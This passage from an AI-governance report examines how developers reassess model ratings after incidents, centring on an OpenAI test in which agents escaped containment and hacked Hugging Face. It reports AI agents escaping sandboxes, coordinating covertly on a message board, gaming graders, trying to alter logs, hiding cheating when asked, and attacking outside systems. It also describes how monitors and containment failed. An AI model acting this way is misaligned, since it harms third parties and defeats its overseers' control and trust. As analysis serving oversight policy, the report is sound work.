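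AISI's record in 2026 is evidence against the strongest version of this objection. In July it published results showing that all five frontier models it tested had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Less than two weeks later, only seven days after discovering the Mythos 5 incident, it named the model and described the attack. Its October report also cast doubt on the explanation most favourable to Anthropic, that better training had made the company's newer models safer.

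The October report gives sceptics more reason for doubt. The institute published it on the same day as Anthropic's report, after the two organisations had shared and discussed their findings. They had also agreed that only a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. These arrangements protected the people the model had targeted and gave both sides better evidence. But outsiders cannot tell whether the discussions changed the institute's wording or delayed its report.

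AISI also had a reputation to protect, because it had designed the test and left internet access open. It could have made its mistakes look smaller by focusing on the model's behaviour. Its August report nevertheless described those mistakes at length. AISI is now introducing tighter network controls and live monitoring, and has given the transcripts to METR for an independent review. METR can check the account of this incident, but not whether AISI has withheld findings about other models.

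Critical reports show that an institute will publish some unwelcome findings, but not that it publishes all of them, and they do not reveal which tests a developer refused to allow. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek provides little evidence on either point, because CAISI did not depend on DeepSeek for access and had no relationship with it to protect.

Governments could reduce the risk by negotiating a limit on how long a developer may delay publication, like the one in the EU's Code of Practice. They could also publish a list of the models for which they had requested access and been refused. Outsiders would then know when a developer had prevented a test or delayed its results, though an institute could still soften its language.

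## When has an incident led a developer to reassess its models?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, but GPT-5.6 Sol, whose system card OpenAI had published on 9 July, also took part.

The incident happened during an OpenAI test rather than through customer misuse. The agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's answers, and OpenAI had removed or reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The company also owned the models, the network and the logs, so no outsider had to work out how to report the problem. Even so, it did not stop the test in response to the early warnings.

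### Eight weeks of warning signs

During training runs for several unreleased models, agents began to leave messages for one another on an internal software service and to reach the internet through it, although OpenAI had intended to prevent both. The first signs came in late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using the service as a message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. Under OpenAI's incident plan, any response depended on somebody recognising this as an incident. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI does not explain what the team did after noticing this.

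On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted security responders to unusual scanning inside the research network. They traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and found that agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI gives no reason, but a hacking test produces traffic that looks like an attack, so the staff may have assumed the behaviour was part of the test. None of the published steps in the incident plan required them to tell the people who rate models.

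The agents used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. The responders shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board, although responders had found it eight days earlier. The leaders had the software repaired before they understood what the models' behaviour implied. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to reach the internet.

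Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network, where agents had continued to attack after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own models were probably responsible, and announced this on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). This time the matter reached the company's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

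Legal deadlines may also have applied from 20 July, when OpenAI learned of its models' involvement. The EU's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have fallen on 25 July. The AI Act may not have covered the unreleased model, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was publicly available. California's rule on models that deceive their developer might also have applied, since OpenAI found that agents had tried to fool its automated graders. It saw little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers.

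OpenAI later conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the software's ability to recognise these behaviours after studying the incident.

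### What outside investigators could check

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

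About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the message board between 7 and 13 July, according to a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026). Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat, partly by trying to alter logs. OpenAI says these attempts did not affect the logs its graders and monitors received.

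The extra effort gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's scoring system for the incident runs did not check how they had obtained an answer. A developer that counts stolen answers as successes will overestimate a model's ability, so an incident like this can cast doubt on high scores as well as low ones. For the scores in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had used a second model to check that each success was genuine.

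The joint investigation covered events from 26 June to 13 July, according to Redwood Research. It therefore left out the observation in late May and the response on 19 July, and outsiders have only OpenAI's account of who knew what at those times.

METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

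### What OpenAI reopened

OpenAI first reconsidered how it contains models during tests. It blocked ExploitGym entirely and removed the exploited service from its test environments. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. It locked away the models' weights and stopped training the main research model on 25 July. It now requires high-risk tests to run in more strongly isolated environments behind two separate layers of network controls.

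The problem extended beyond OpenAI's own network. OpenAI later disclosed that a configuration error had let its models go online during hacking exercises run by Irregular, a security company that tests them. Irregular had meant to isolate the exercises from the internet. OpenAI now gives its testing partners recommended security controls for riskier work.

OpenAI also now requires software to monitor the reasoning and actions of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) and evaluations that involve tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

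On 27 June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The most severe alerts now page safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This still depends on people responding, so OpenAI is also working on ways to end a test automatically if they don't.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Models that rarely gave up had turned to riskier methods when they could find no legitimate answer. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is training models to report that a task is broken or to stop safely.

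On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would also revise its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as at release. The framework already requires stronger safeguards during development for a model rated Critical. But the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, and a research model that it never meant to release. The planned revision could extend safeguards during development to such models. The 2025 version was still current when Zhu compared developers' frameworks in September.

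### A new test of behaviour

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol again after the incident, but the new test measured its behaviour. Staff took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems, to see whether a model would attack those instead of solving the task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests when run without its production safeguards, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

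In a separate experiment, OpenAI found that giving models the instructions and software used in its products could reduce their tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. It also found that an automatic reviewer in those products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results support OpenAI's view that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident, although some of the experiments were preliminary. They do not show how a model would behave for an attacker who had bypassed those safeguards.

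Astra's perfect result also needs to be interpreted cautiously. OpenAI amended the model's system card on 9 September to explain how the test related to Astra's training and to the incident. It added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The UK institute's simulated exercises produced the opposite ranking, with Astra attacking more often than Sol. The two tests used different conditions, but a test modelled on a single incident can miss related behaviour.

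### Did OpenAI review GPT-5.6 Sol's rating?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a formal review of GPT-5.6 Sol's capability rating after the incident, though it did promise some kind of review. On 24 July, it told Fortune (2026) that outside advisers and the Safety and Security Committee were taking part in its investigation. Four days later, it added that it would take the completed investigation to that committee and the Safety Advisory Group "under our Preparedness Framework".

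The advisory group assesses models' capabilities, so this could have included Sol's rating. OpenAI confirmed in the technical report that its investigation and repairs had gone through its safety governance processes. It described what the two bodies do, but reported no decision about Sol's rating and no rating for the research model.

OpenAI originally rated Sol High for cybersecurity, below Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

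To rule out Critical, testers had given Sol a large computing budget to search widely used, well-protected software for flaws. Sol found promising leads but never produced a complete attack. OpenAI concluded that Sol had been unable to carry out attacks on hardened targets autonomously from start to finish. Irregular had also noted weaknesses in Sol's ability to attack such targets, coordinate an operation and avoid detection.

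The incident casts some doubt on that conclusion. In July, OpenAI said the incident implied that the abilities measured in tests of models such as Sol apply in the real world. It later wrote that autonomous agents had shown they could "successfully attack hardened production environments". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts saw the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached Critical.

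But Sol's part in the attack was limited. One Sol agent repeated a method that another agent had already used and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but failed to gain much wider access. Others used stolen credentials to read or copy small amounts of private data. The research model, which OpenAI had trained specifically for persistence and teamwork, found most of the route in. On this evidence, Sol could exploit a path that a stronger attacker had opened, which is less than either definition of Critical requires.

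The case for checking the rating again is that Sol might be able to do more under better conditions. The message board was in effect a new method of elicitation, and an attacker could also let many agents share their discoveries or pair Sol with another model. The most direct way to find out whether the original conclusion still held would be to test Sol agents that could cooperate with each other without the research model's help.

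The incident may have revealed less about capability than it first seemed. Epoch AI argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that expert assessments and cybersecurity tests had already led it to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. If so, the surprise was mainly that the models actually carried one out, which would explain why OpenAI concentrated on behaviour and containment. The rating would still be in question, because less than two weeks earlier OpenAI had concluded that Sol could not complete such attacks in its tests.

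OpenAI had an obvious occasion to reassess Sol on 6 August, when it released an updated version in ChatGPT. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, again rates the model High and below Critical. The new version passed 10 of the 12 simulated network attacks that OpenAI counted. OpenAI said it ruled out Critical because the new version's measured capabilities were similar to those of the July version, which it had also rated below Critical.

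OpenAI can use that comparison to check that an update has not made a model much more capable, but not to confirm that the July rating was correct, because if it had underestimated the first version, it would underestimate the second in the same way. OpenAI did not mention the incident in the card. The next day it again described Sol as High, and in September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so Sol's published rating had not risen by then.

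OpenAI may have conducted a private review. Its Frontier Governance Framework can require a reassessment after a serious incident, but OpenAI does not promise to publish the result. The advisory group could reasonably have decided that Sol's limited role did not justify a higher rating. But outsiders cannot tell whether the group considered and rejected a change or discussed only the repairs.

### The separate finding about Astra

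On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the next day. The announcement came 17 days after OpenAI's statement on Hugging Face, but the company attributes the finding to expert assessments and to internal evaluations over the preceding few days.

Astra did not take part in the Hugging Face break-in. A research model from the same family, trained differently after the initial stage, joined the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. OpenAI does not cite that model's actions as a reason for Astra's rating.

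The doubt alone led OpenAI to change how it developed Astra. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the slowdown may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model's development specifically over cyber concerns.

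OpenAI then gathered stronger evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a test of whether models can build attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and also found two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it turned unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system into working attacks. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement, and released the model two days later.

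OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after the incident, then strengthened them again when it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It also began requiring Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely. However, only the second event involved a formal capability determination, and it concerned a model that OpenAI had not yet released. That determination was part of ordinary pre-release testing, which does not depend on an incident.

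### Reassessments at Anthropic

Anthropic has also documented reassessments after incidents and misuse. In August 2026, it raised part of its overall risk assessment, the clearest case of a developer changing a published risk rating partly because of incidents. The more capable internal models it disclosed at the same time may also have contributed to the change.

Anthropic reconsidered its biological classifier because researchers had used Claude for work on venoms and toxins. The company did not claim that the researchers meant harm, so the cases are better evidence that the classifier could not tell medical from hostile purposes than that the model had caused harm.

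The table compares these cases with the OpenAI incident and with Anthropic's response to Amazon's report on Fable 5.

| Event | What the developer reconsidered | Capability rating of a released model |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI: containment, monitoring, training plans, framework and GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour | No change announced |
| Incidents in cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Anthropic: its models' behaviour and part of the overall risk assessment | No change announced |
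| Research on venoms and toxins, 2026 | Anthropic: whether its classifier could do its job | No change announced |
| Amazon's report on Fable 5, 2026 | Anthropic: how much ability the bypass had exposed, and one classifier | No change; weaker models could do the same |

Anthropic's investigation after the UK test of Mythos 5 and OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update also concerned how models behaved. In the Fable 5 case, however, Anthropic examined capability directly. It could do so quickly because the report contained specific outputs that Anthropic could try to reproduce with other models. Such a simple comparison isn't possible for an incident as complicated as the Hugging Face break-in, because many agents contributed and two models shared their discoveries.

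These cases cover only two companies, not the whole industry. Google DeepMind, Meta and others may have reassessed models without announcing it, or in documents that attracted less attention. Developers have had many possible occasions to reassess. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Many of these would not call for a new capability rating, because an agent that fakes a result may be misbehaving without showing any ability that its developer had missed.

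## Which signals justify a new evaluation, and what can follow from it?

A developer that receives hundreds of signals a year can't run a full evaluation after each one, but it needs a reliable way to find the few that show a rating is wrong. Published documents already contain most of what it would need. METR lists testing before and after deployment, and internal and external oversight, among the common elements of safety frameworks. OpenAI outlines how its staff sort and investigate incidents, and how low-cost automated tests can lead to more thorough ones. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to broaden an assessment when the evidence warrants it. No major developer appears to have combined these elements into a single published procedure for handling outside evidence.

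### From signal to decision

Such a procedure could have six steps:

1. Verify the signal. Staff check that the event or result is genuine, which model it concerns, and whether they already have another report of the same event.
2. Reproduce it on the current version of the model, with the finder's own tools, prompts and computing budget where possible.
3. Decide whether it bears on the model's capabilities, its safeguards, the overall risk or the framework.
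4. Run a light-touch evaluation if the answer is still uncertain and could change a decision.
5. Escalate to a full evaluation if the light one suggests that the existing judgement may be wrong.
6. Record the decision and the reasons for it, and publish as much as is safe.

Suppose the researcher with the improved hacking software tells the developer that the model solved 45 of 100 tasks, when the developer had recorded 20. Staff run her software on the current version, and the model solves 44 of the same tasks. She did not bypass any safeguard, so the result bears on the capability determination. Staff then carry out the light-touch evaluation by trying her software on 30 new tasks of similar difficulty. If the model solves 14, the improvement is probably general, and the developer should start a full evaluation. If it solves only six, she may have tuned her software to the original tasks,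 and the developer can leave the rating unchanged and record why.

A failed attempt to reproduce a result is weaker evidence than a successful one. If a model succeeds on 5% of independent attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time, so staff who give up after ten will dismiss many true reports. Staff usually can't repeat a real break-in, but they can build a simulated network with similar defences and give the model the attackers' tools.

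OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already has two levels of testing. Covered models first go through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores on these tests indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. After the tests, the Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory trial or an assessment by outside experts.

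OpenAI designed these tests mainly for new models and versions, and Google did the same with its lightweight tests. Staff who repeat them on an unchanged model will get roughly the same score as before. So a light-touch evaluation after an outside finding has to include whatever was new in that finding, such as the researcher's software or an attacker's way of combining two models.

| Signal | Judgement it bears on | Reasonable next step |
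|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that produces nothing the developer's testers hadn't already seen | Safeguards | Repair the safeguard and test it again |
| An outside score well above the developer's own, on the same version | Capabilities | Light-touch evaluation with the outsiders' method |
| A confirmed attack in which the model did something its testers thought it couldn't | Capabilities, and safeguards if they were active | Light-touch evaluation at once; full evaluation if it supports the finding |
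| An agent that breaks out of a test or deceives people | Overall risk | Test of behaviour; capability evaluation if the agent used an unexpected skill |
| Severe harm of a kind that no threshold covers | Framework | Review of the framework |
| A large loss in which the model's part is unknown | None yet | Search for logs and other evidence |

A developer can act on an alert without giving the model a worse rating. According to a November 2025 Future of Life Institute comparison of safety frameworks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyber misuse but not the Critical Capability Level above it. Google responded by testing more often and introducing safeguards sooner. Under its current framework, Google may also adjust the alert threshold if it finds that a model is still far from the Critical Capability Level and the risk is acceptable.

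OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Outsiders would need only the date of the signal, the judgement being reconsidered, the outcome and the main reason for it. A decision not to test is also worth publishing, because someone outside the company may know that the reason given is wrong.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has rated a released model below a capability threshold but thinks there is a 2% chance it is above. A security firm is investigating attacks that involve the model. If the model is above the threshold, there is a 60% chance that the firm will report an attack that seems to require above-threshold capability. If the model is below the threshold, the chance of such a report is still 10%, because investigators sometimes overestimate how much a model contributed.

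The firm publishes a report. The developer can use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability after new evidence, to calculate the chance that the model is above the threshold:

(0.02 × 0.60) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.012 ÷ 0.110 ≈ 11%

In the same calculation with 1,000 models, 20 are above the threshold, and the firm reports on 12 of them. It also reports on 98 of the 980 models below the threshold, so only 12 of the 110 models with a report are above it. A report therefore raises the probability that a model's rating is wrong more than fivefold, but the rating is still probably right.

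Now suppose that two more firms, with the same probabilities, report on different attacks. The reports are independent if, for a model on a given side of the threshold, one firm's report doesn't make another's more likely. In that case, among the 1,000 models, about 4.3 of those above the threshold and one of those below it would receive all three reports. For a model with all three, the chance of being above the threshold rises to about 82%.

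If all three firms describe a single campaign, the chance that the rating is wrong stays near 11%. If one firm overestimates the model's part in the attack, others relying on the same evidence will probably make the same mistake. A developer that merely counted reports would mistakenly conclude that the rating was probably wrong. Firms do report on the same campaign, as when Microsoft and Anthropic each described parts of one Russian espionage operation.

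Suppose also that finding a wrong rating would avert $20 million in losses. The expected value of finding out is $20 million times the chance that the rating is wrong.

| Evidence | Chance that the model is above the threshold | Expected value of finding out |
|---|---|---|
| One firm investigates and reports nothing | 0.9% | $180,000 |
| No evidence yet | 2% | $400,000 |
| One report, or three of one campaign | 11% | $2.2 million |
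| Two independent reports | 42% | $8.5 million |
| Three independent reports | 82% | $16.3 million |

A light-touch evaluation that costs $200,000 is clearly worthwhile after one report, while a full evaluation at $3 million becomes worthwhile only after a second independent report. With these numbers, the light test would be worthwhile even before any evidence arrived, which supports running routine checks as well as triggered ones.

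The table assumes that every test is accurate, which would make the $3 million test unnecessary because the $200,000 one would give the same answer. Suppose instead that the $200,000 test gives a positive result for 80% of models above the threshold and 10% of those below it. After one report, a positive result would raise the chance that the model is above the threshold from 11% to 49%. Finding out for certain would be worth $9.9 million, enough to justify the full evaluation. A negative result would lower the chance to 2.6% and the value to about $530,000, so the developer could stop there.

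The conclusion also depends heavily on how often firms report such attacks for models below the threshold. If this rate were 30% instead of 10%, one report would raise the chance to only 4%, and three independent reports would raise it to 14%, still just short of what would justify the full evaluation. Developers could estimate this rate better if they recorded how earlier signals turned out.

The example omits the cost of restricting a safe model and assumes the developer finds the error in time to prevent the whole loss. The $20 million is also far below the harms that frameworks mainly address. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

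Suppose a wrong rating could lead to a $200 billion catastrophe. If it did so in one case in 1,000, the expected loss from a wrong rating would be $200 million, and a full evaluation would be worth its cost even at the initial 2%. At one in 100,000, the expected loss would be $2 million, and a full evaluation would never be worth its cost. Nobody can reliably tell which rate is closer to the truth, and money is a poor measure of thousands of deaths. For such harms, a fixed rule is safer than a calculation that a developer can reverse by changing one guess. The rule might require a light-touch evaluation after every verified signal that bears on the model's capabilities.

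### Who should decide whether to test?

The developer pays for the test, but other people may suffer most of the losses. Suppose the company in the example would bear only $2 million of the $20 million, through lawsuits and lost customers. After one report, finding out would be worth about $218,000 to the company, barely more than the light test costs. After three independent reports, it would be worth $1.6 million, still less than the full evaluation costs. The company would run that evaluation only if it also counted other people's losses or if somebody required it.

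A worse rating is expensive. OpenAI reported that its stricter security for research in 2026 had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If the model is already on the market, the company may also have to admit that it sold the model with too little protection.

Developers can also misjudge their models in good faith. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The article also reports that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July, which the company described as streamlining before a possible stock market listing.

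Self-interest can also favour caution, since a public disaster could ruin a developer. OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of a suspected Critical rating. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company presented its new measures as a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the breach. But OpenAI had not yet released Astra, so it had no customers to lose and no earlier public rating to correct.

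Company executives still make most of these decisions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, welcomed the framework's new capability levels and tighter security but criticised its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at all from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

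OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. These institutions would also have the expertise to judge evidence that emerges after release, but they would need explicit authority to reopen a model's rating. The EU comes closest to this arrangement, because its scientific panel can issue an alert that leads the Commission to evaluate a model. OpenAI intends to involve outside organisations as it revises its framework, but has not promised to let them decide when it must test.

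An outside body could have limited power to order new evaluations. For example, it could order a light-touch evaluation after two independent reports, and a full one if the first found evidence of a problem. In deciding, it would consider losses to the public as well as to the company. It would also see reports about several developers' models, so it could recognise when three reports described the same campaign or when a new technique worked on every model.

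Cost is the most obvious objection. At $200,000 each, light tests for 300 signals would cost $60 million a year. If staff first tried to verify and reproduce each signal, and only 30 passed, the tests would cost $6 million. A large developer could afford that, but a small one might not be able to, so the body would need to consider a company's size or share the costs across the industry.

Developers also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A detailed public explanation could show attackers how to get more out of a model, and a test loses value once its questions appear in training data. The outside body could receive the details in confidence and publish only the outcome. It would then hold dangerous information about several companies' models, so it would need strong security.

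False alarms are harder to avoid. A competitor could submit misleading reports to burden a rival with tests, and defenders could lose a useful tool while staff investigated. In the worked example, there is still an 18% chance that the original rating was right after three independent reports. The body should therefore demand evidence that its staff can check and keep early restrictions temporary.

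In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It ultimately wants safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power, but doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

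The comparison is weaker still for a released model. Unlike an aircraft, a released model can gain abilities when outsiders write new software around it. It also faces people searching for ways to make it fail, whereas most failures that aircraft engineers plan for have other causes. A safety case would still help developers handle later evidence. If it listed the assumptions behind its conclusion, staff could compare each new finding with that list.

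### What can follow from a worse rating

The usual response is to strengthen safeguards. OpenAI will start work on them when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before it formally determines that the model has done so. A model rated High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release, as well as tighter security. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI's guidelines also call for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

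OpenAI's response to the possible Critical rating for Astra included isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and stronger encryption for the model's weights. The company also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. It could take these steps without interrupting any customer's work because the model was unreleased.

OpenAI's rule against deploying a High model without sufficient safeguards implies that it should add them to, or withdraw, a released model whose rating rises to High, but the rule sets no deadline. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI does not specify how confident it must be that safeguards work. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much evidence the company would need before it restored full access.

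Restricting access is less disruptive than withdrawing a model completely. The developer can reserve the model's most dangerous abilities for users it has vetted, such as security teams that need to find the same flaws as attackers. It can also limit tools or the number of attempts. A limit on attempts would help if researchers had needed 50 attempts per task to get a worrying result, although a determined attacker might spread the attempts over many accounts.

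Withdrawal is the surest way to stop new use of a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, though it did so because of export controls, not a worse rating. Every customer loses access, including defenders, so withdrawal makes most sense when the possible harm is severe and the developer can't add adequate safeguards quickly.

Governments may also need to know, because early notice would let them warn hospitals, banks or power companies before the developer has finished its own fixes. If a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities, possibly including test results and plans to reduce the risk. This is only an aim, and Google decides whether a risk is unmitigated. The EU's requirement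 to send updated Model Reports to the AI Office is firmer.

### Weights that anyone can download

Most of these responses depend on the developer controlling the servers that run the model. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API on 23 October 2026, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the full weights by 4 November. For those 12 days, the company could have responded to a worrying report by restricting the model or cancelling the release of the weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, Moonshot can still correct its rating but can't withdraw the model, and users can remove safeguards and ignore later updates.

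Moonshot therefore tried to reduce the danger in advance. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these cuts.

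The reduction is real but small compared with the model's overall progress. The earlier Kimi K3 scored only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so a model whose weights are public can become far better at hacking through later training, even if that training leaves out hacking material. Few attackers have Moonshot's computing power, but a well-funded group could train either model further and add back some of the missing material.

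Evaluators therefore have to do most of their work before the weights become public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one such early test. Moonshot had launched K3 on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The institutes found that K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models with strong cyber abilities. A more worrying result could still have persuaded Moonshot to delay the release.

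Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. The planned release date for its weights had already passed. Moonshot could use the finding to improve later models, warn users or change the version on its own servers, but it couldn't change copies that people had downloaded.

This also reduces the value of testing again. If the developer in the worked example had already released the weights and could prevent only a tenth of the $20 million loss, finding the truth after one report would be worth $218,000 instead of $2.2 million. A light test would still be worth slightly more than it costs, because defenders and governments could use the result. The same money would achieve much more before release, when the developer could still keep the weights private.

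Downloadable weights have benefits that count against a general ban. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. A sensible compromise is to require a larger safety margin for such models, include further training in the evaluation, and provide hosted access for a period before releasing the weights.

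### When other companies' models count

Even a developer that controls its own model may decide that strong safeguards achieve little if people can get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks both allow for this through clauses on marginal risk, the risk a model adds when other models are already available. A rival's model can therefore lead a company to accept weaker safeguards even though its own model's rating hasn't changed.

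OpenAI may adjust its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any such adjustment.

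The Safety Advisory Group also considers other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the duty to make an announcement does not clearly cover these ordinary decisions. Those models could therefore influence OpenAI's judgement without the public learning about it.

Google's wording is looser. When it assesses a model that has reached a misuse threshold, it may conclude that a release adds little risk because similarly capable models have few protections. It may also accept weaker security for a model's weights if it at least matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google does not promise to announce either decision or to remain more careful than the least careful company.

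The argument for these clauses is that safeguards can burden legitimate users while stopping few attackers. Suppose 100 attackers want to use a model, and 90 of them could switch to an equally good rival. Blocking all 100 on one service would stop only ten, while the same safeguards might interrupt thousands of legitimate users. Google argues that some protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. A strict company could also lose customers to a careless one, with little gain in safety.

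But if both companies in this example blocked the attackers, all 100 would have to give up or settle for something worse. When each company counts only the ten attackers it can stop alone, both may decide that the safeguards aren't worthwhile. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* interpreted OpenAI's clause as a sign of growing competitive pressure. OpenAI's conditions limit this danger, but a company can greatly weaken its safeguards and still be more protective than a rival that has almost none.

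Downloadable weights make the problem worse, because the developer can't restore the safeguards that users remove. Other models can also affect a decision to release weights. Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, and the cuts brought K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it. If DeepSeek's model had scored 92%, Moonshot could have released the stronger version and still met its aim on that test.

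The clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards because a rival's model is equally capable would be easier to defend if evidence about other models could also justify more caution. When a rival's model unexpectedly carries out an attack, a developer with a similar model has reason to check whether its own tests missed the same ability. The EU's Code already treats a serious incident involving a similar model as a possible reason to update a Model Report. A developer that relies on such a clause should also treat a rival model's capabilities as a reason to test its own model.
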